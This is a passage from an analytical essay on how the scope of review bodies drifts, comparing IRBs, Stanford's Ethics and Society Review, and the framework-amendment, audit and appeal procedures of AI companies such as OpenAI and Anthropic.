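A review body's scope can drift even when its rules are well written. Managers hand it new duties because it already reviews every case, while executives who want to release a product may remove the checks that delay it. Universities and AI companies have tried to prevent this by giving some of the work to other committees, restricting changes to the rules and bringing in outsiders. Most of these arrangements deal with one cause of drift and do little about the others.

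### Giving duties to other committees

In October 2002 the Institute of Medicine proposed confining institutional review boards (IRBs) to ethics. Some boards of eight to ten people were handling 3,000 studies, according to Relias Media's *IOM's recommendations call for new name and more focused role for IRBs*. Under the plan, one committee would judge a study's science and another would review the researchers' financial interests. Both would report to the board, renamed the Research Ethics Review Board, which would then have more time for questions such as whether volunteers understood the risks.

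The plan would have reduced intensification by taking added duties away from the board. The number of studies to review would not have fallen, because the Institute also wanted Congress to require protection for people in all research, whoever paid for it.

The extra committees needed money. Timothy Jost, who helped write the plan, said that a university should turn down a grant if the sponsor refused to cover the cost of review. The Alliance for Human Research Protection, an advocacy group, objected that institutions would be policing their own conflicts of interest. Daniel Federman, who chaired the group that wrote the plan, wanted outsiders on the committees that examined a university's own interests, but thought fully external committees were impractical.

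Dividing the work can also leave gaps. In a case like the fatal asthma study at Johns Hopkins, the science committee and the ethics board might each assume that the other had checked the drug's history. Schuett and colleagues similarly worry that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect an AI ethics board to do it. A simple precaution is to write down which committee must answer each question.

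IRBs already share some work with specialists. A biosafety committee reviews laboratory work with altered genes or dangerous microbes, including the risk to staff and neighbors if something escapes. A data monitoring board reviews a trial's results while the trial is running, including comparisons that the researchers are not allowed to see. In 2002 one such board recommended stopping part of the Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial of hormone treatment, because breast cancer was more common among the women taking hormones. An IRB that reads a summary once a year could easily have missed this difference.

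These committees reduce an IRB's workload and also provide information and skills it lacks. At an AI company, the nearest equivalents would be a team that approves test environments and another that monitors models in use, both of which OpenAI needed in July 2026.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University created a separate panel to consider the long-range social effects that IRBs must disregard. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, described the panel's first year, when it reviewed AI projects that a university institute wanted to fund.

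Researchers wrote a statement, usually about a page long, on how their project might harm society and what they would do about it. At least two professors, one from a related field and one from a different field, read each proposal and rated their concern from 1 to 5. The panel met to discuss the most worrying proposals. It let some projects through with comments and asked the researchers on others to respond first. It then made a recommendation to the institute, which made the final decision but released no money until the review was over.

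One team planned to build AI tutors that would learn how to keep students from dropping out. The panel pointed out that the system might concentrate on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The researchers promised to consult experts on educational equity throughout the project. The panel also asked whether the tutor would replace teachers, and the researchers agreed to design it for classrooms with a teacher present.

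The panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six large ones and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey. Of these respondents, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

The ethics review often had little influence. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, only four could name something concrete they had changed, although six others expected the review to shape later work. One team considered rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Some of the researchers had applied for the grant partly because of the review, so they may have been unusually sympathetic to it. The results show that researchers will accept this kind of review and sometimes change their plans because of it, but nobody measured whether it prevented any harm.

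The panel also had trouble keeping to its subject. Fourteen of the 35 statements on small projects discussed matters that belonged to the IRB, such as consent and data security, and the panel itself raised such matters on six projects. One researcher said the later rounds of questions felt like "busy work" and much like dealing with an IRB. The panel had a clear remit and was only a year old, so creating a separate body is evidently not enough to avoid duplicating the old one. Bernstein and colleagues rewrote the instructions to explain which questions belonged to the panel and which to the IRB.

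The panel's reviews mainly took up professors' time. Bernstein and colleagues estimated that if staff screened the proposals first, professors would need to read only about half of them. The panel would need a change like this to handle 100 or 400 proposals.

### Rules for changing a mandate

A mandate is the written statement of what a review body examines and why. The simplest way to protect it is to require written reasons for every change. If the officials who narrowed the interview exemption in 1986 had needed to name the harm that worried them, someone might have noticed that the government was changing its position. Writing a page of reasons takes very little effort, but it won't stop an executive determined to make a bad change.

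Written reasons also don't provide staff for an added duty. Whoever adds a duty should have to supply the hours or find an equal amount of work to cut. In the earlier calculation, a team with 200 hours and ten dangerous cases caught 86% of the flaws. If the legal department added a four-hour check to each case, the team would have 16 hours left per case and would catch 80%. The legal department would therefore have to supply 40 hours of staff time or agree with the team on 40 hours of other work to drop.

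In 2011 the British government adopted a similar rule for business regulation, "one in, one out," which compared what regulations cost businesses. A safety committee that counted only costs might drop a vital test to make room for a trivial one, so the person proposing the cut should have to justify it as well.

Expiry dates can keep old requirements from piling up. An extra form could lapse after a year unless someone showed that it had helped reviewers find a problem. The same rule would be dangerous for a test of catastrophic risk, because a company could get rid of the test by doing nothing.

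Removals should have the opposite default, with a deleted risk returning to the list after a year unless the company makes the case for deleting it again. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to defend its removal of persuasion or restore it by April 2026, regardless of what the law required.

Removals should otherwise go through the same steps as additions. The company would explain why the risk no longer belongs on the list, name the team that will take it over, and check that the team has time for the work. Urgent additions need an exception because reviewers may have to start testing for a new danger the same day. Reviewers could add the test for 90 days while the company completes the full procedure.

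A company should also apply a looser rule only to models whose review has not yet begun. Otherwise it may rewrite the rule to suit a model waiting for release. This restriction would sometimes delay a harmless model because of an outdated requirement, so an outside reviewer could grant exceptions.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic change their frameworks

OpenAI explains how it amends its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers its legal duties. The table compares that procedure with the one in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on July 8.

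| | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes changes | The Safety Advisory Group, several department heads or executives | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who controls them | The legal department runs the process; a board committee sees major changes "for oversight" | The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
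| Publication | Major changes and the reasons for them, within 30 days afterward | The new text and a list of differences, by the day it takes effect |
| Staff for added duties | No specific rule | The officer oversees whether resources are sufficient |
| Expiry dates | None | None |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that can appoint members of Anthropic's board.

Anthropic is stricter than OpenAI about the approval and timing of changes. Under OpenAI's procedure, the public might learn of a change only after the company has released a model under it. But OpenAI lets its safety staff propose changes and promises to explain the major ones, whereas Anthropic promises only to list the differences, though it usually gives reasons too. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework also came with a list of changes in 2025, but the blogger thezvi warned readers not to rely on it because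 it was incomplete.

Anthropic tries to keep its policy from expanding in scope by stating the policy's purpose. It wants the policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, so it covers other legal duties in separate documents. This limits the policy's scope, but it doesn't reduce the reviewers' workload if the same people have to carry out all the documents.

The company's record of changes also contains rare first-hand evidence that routine testing can displace deeper work. Anthropic used to require a comprehensive assessment after every three months of improvements to a model. It found that teams were prioritizing frequent tests over more thorough tests and better methods, so in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that its most recent tests had been three days late and that some had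 been run without basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. Anthropic was justifying its decision to relax its own rule, so its explanation deserves some suspicion. Still, the explanation is plausible, and admitting that some tests were weak was against the company's interest.

Another change is harder to judge. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic loosened its stronger security standard, which no longer had to protect against model theft by sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously made an explicit exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. It argued that criminals were more likely to get past a model's safeguards than to steal the model, and that few employees would be able to steal it. That may be right, but the company called the change "a minor revision," and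 the public can't tell whether Claude Opus 4 would have met the earlier standard. Applying the looser rules only to later models would have avoided this uncertainty.

A deadline needs a consequence for missing it. OpenAI, for example, expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level, but apparently put Astra at that level without doing so. A binding rule could have kept Astra from release until the update was ready. Such a rule would have worked because delaying the release would have been expensive for OpenAI.

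### Binding decisions and overrides

If a company can ignore its reviewers, procedures for changing their mandate don't protect much. Schuett and colleagues describe several ways to give an ethics board more power. A contract can make an outside board's decisions binding, while a committee of employees has little legal power over its employer and can be disbanded at any time. The contract could also require the company's directors to match the board's voting majority to override it. Even so, a company could break the contract and pay the penalty.

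Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board that could make binding decisions, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts. It had a budget of $20 million a year, which Meta paid several years in advance through a trust, so the company could not easily cut the board's funding over an unwelcome ruling. An AI company would give up much more by letting outsiders block its best model than Meta did by letting them restore a deleted post.

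Binding power is a defense against commercial pressure, but one of the Stanford researchers doubted that the panel should be able to block funding when it would face no consequences for approving a harmful project. Holding the panel accountable for its mistakes would fix that, but it would also give the panel the same reason an IRB has to ask for extra safeguards.

Stanford's arrangement is a good compromise. The panel could not veto a project, but researchers got no money until it had finished its review. Bernstein and colleagues suggest a company could require review before giving a team something it needs, such as permission to hire. Computing time would probably work better for AI. OpenAI's advisory group has less leverage than Stanford's panel, because leadership can act without waiting for its advice.

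Anthropic normally lets its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide. They need approval from both the board and the Trust if a major part of their case is that other companies' models already pose similar dangers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes this condition. Requiring wider agreement here is sensible because a company in a race can nearly always point to a reckless rival. It also takes up directors' time only when someone makes that argument.

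### Appeals

When an IRB refuses a study, the researcher can only ask the same board to reconsider. This protects volunteers by preventing a dean who wants the grant money from overruling the board. It also means that a board that has misread its remit judges its own mistake, as with the demand to review Ronald Reagan's archived speeches. Canada's national policy requires institutions to provide an appeal committee for researchers whose studies are still refused after reconsideration.

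A university could allow outside appeals only on whether a study falls within the board's mandate, which would limit the added bureaucracy that Haggerty objected to. Someone who knows the rules could settle most such appeals in an hour, without repeating the ethics review.

If only applicants can appeal, appeals can only make review more lenient. An AI company should also hear appeals from employees who think its reviewers approved something dangerous. Anthropic's staff can anonymously report possible violations of its policy, and a board member can receive the report if it concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. Employees should also be able to appeal when reviewers followed the rules but misjudged the model. These appeals would take time to hear, and some would be weak, so the first step could be a short discussion with a specialist who had not worked on the case.

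### Google's outside council

Outside reviewers also need people to accept them. In 2019 Google announced an eight-member council on AI ethics that would meet four times a year. Employees petitioned against two members, and another member resigned in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google closed the council a week after announcing it.

Google's council collapsed before it reviewed anything, so its failure is not evidence about whether outside review works. Schuett and colleagues conclude that the first appointments are particularly important, and that a formation committee with enough time and expertise should often make them. This would take longer than having executives pick the members, but Google's quicker method left it without a council. The council's four planned meetings a year would also have been too few to review individual releases.

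A company can also keep a council and ignore it. Axon announced its taser drones without consulting its ethics board. Most of the members resigned in protest, but a board can use that form of pressure only once.

### Internal and independent audits

An internal audit department checks whether a company's controls work and reports to the board of directors, so the managers it checks can't easily suppress its findings. Such departments are standard at banks and listed companies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such a department could examine at an AI developer.

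Auditors could check whether tests of the model detect dangerous abilities, whether the systems around it raise alarms, or, in a governance audit, whether the people in charge can stop a release. Gomez and colleagues rate model audits as the most expensive, the most disruptive and the quickest to go out of date, and governance audits as the cheapest and the slowest to go out of date. A company that wants a cheap audit is therefore likely to choose a governance audit, which relies most on documents.

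Audits of the surrounding systems may give the most benefit for the effort. Before the Hugging Face break-in, an auditor without hacking expertise could have compared the models OpenAI was running with the ones it was monitoring, and might have found the research model that nobody was watching.

Employees can see more of a company's secrets than outsiders can, but they depend on it for their salaries. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team, with an internal head of audit and outside specialists. They also note that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover about three releases, mostly after the models were already out. More frequent audits would take more time from the safety staff who answer the auditors' questions. Their proposal is based on auditing in other industries, and they did not test it at an AI company.

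Another weakness of internal audit is that the company can abolish it. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A company can't drop these audits when they become inconvenient. But auditing a company against its own promises gives it another reason to promise little.

Auditors may also end up counting documents, as IRB inspectors did. Anthropic's policy already provides for an outside review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." Anthropic also plans to have outside experts judge the reasoning in its risk reports, which is much more useful, but it is required to do so only if the Trust asks, or if a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important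 information.

Auditors can test reviewers' judgment directly by giving the original evidence from a closed case to specialists who don't know the outcome, then comparing their decision with the original one. They can also submit a test report with a hidden flaw, much as GAO once sent a fictitious medical device to IRBs. Both methods take a lot of time. Repeating ten reviews at 20 hours each would take 200 hours, as long as the originals took in the earlier calculation, so auditors would probably repeat two or three.

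Companies can narrow the scope of an outside check too. OpenAI's program for embedded assessors has procedures for setting the scope of the work, resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. Yet Apollo Research, one of the four organizations involved, has complained that OpenAI narrowed Apollo's work. Auditors should be free to publish a list of what they asked to see and what the company refused. Anthropic says its outside reviewers may publish concerns about its conduct during a review, as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

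### Measures of drift

Few review bodies publish figures that would show whether their scope is drifting. Stanford's panel published a count of how often it and the researchers had strayed into topics that the IRB covers. An AI company could keep a similar record of how its reviewers spend their time and what difference they make.

The figures below are invented. They describe a company whose top-tier cases are those that could lead to a catastrophe.

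| Measure | January to March | October to December |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' total hours | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Hours on top-tier cases | 620 (62%) | 430 (41%) |
| Top-tier cases | 5 | 5 |
| Other cases in full review | 7 | 16 |
| Top-tier decisions changed by review | 3 | 3 |
| Other decisions changed by review | 1 | 1 |
| Misfiled cases found among 20 quick-track files | 1 | 1 |
| Recommendations that leadership rejected | 0 | 1 |
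| Risks removed from the list | 0 | 1, no reason recorded |

The reviewers worked slightly longer at the end of the year, but their time on each top-tier case fell from 124 hours to 86. Nine more ordinary cases went to full review, yet full review changed the same number of ordinary decisions as before. Most likely, cautious sorters sent up harmless cases. The board should have someone read a few of those files and, if the cases were harmless, tell the reviewers to send similar ones back to the quick track.

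The last two rows suggest narrowing in the same period. A company that tracked only its reviewers' hours would have missed this, though it would have noticed the creep. Leadership may have had good reasons for rejecting the recommendation and removing the risk, but the directors should ask for those reasons.

Recording hours takes a few minutes a day. The greater danger is that people will try to improve the figures instead of the review. Reviewers could keep top-tier files open longer than necessary, or ask for trivial edits so that more decisions counted as changed. The company should therefore count a decision as changed only if review altered the safeguards, the access a model gets or the release itself. It should also not use the figures to decide bonuses. With only five top-tier cases in a quarter, one unusual model could cause most of a change in the figures, so a full year's figures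 are a better guide.

If review changes fewer decisions over time, product teams may have learned to fix problems beforehand, or reviewers may have stopped finding them. A test case with a hidden flaw can help tell the two apart, because attentive reviewers should catch the flaw however well teams prepare their own cases.
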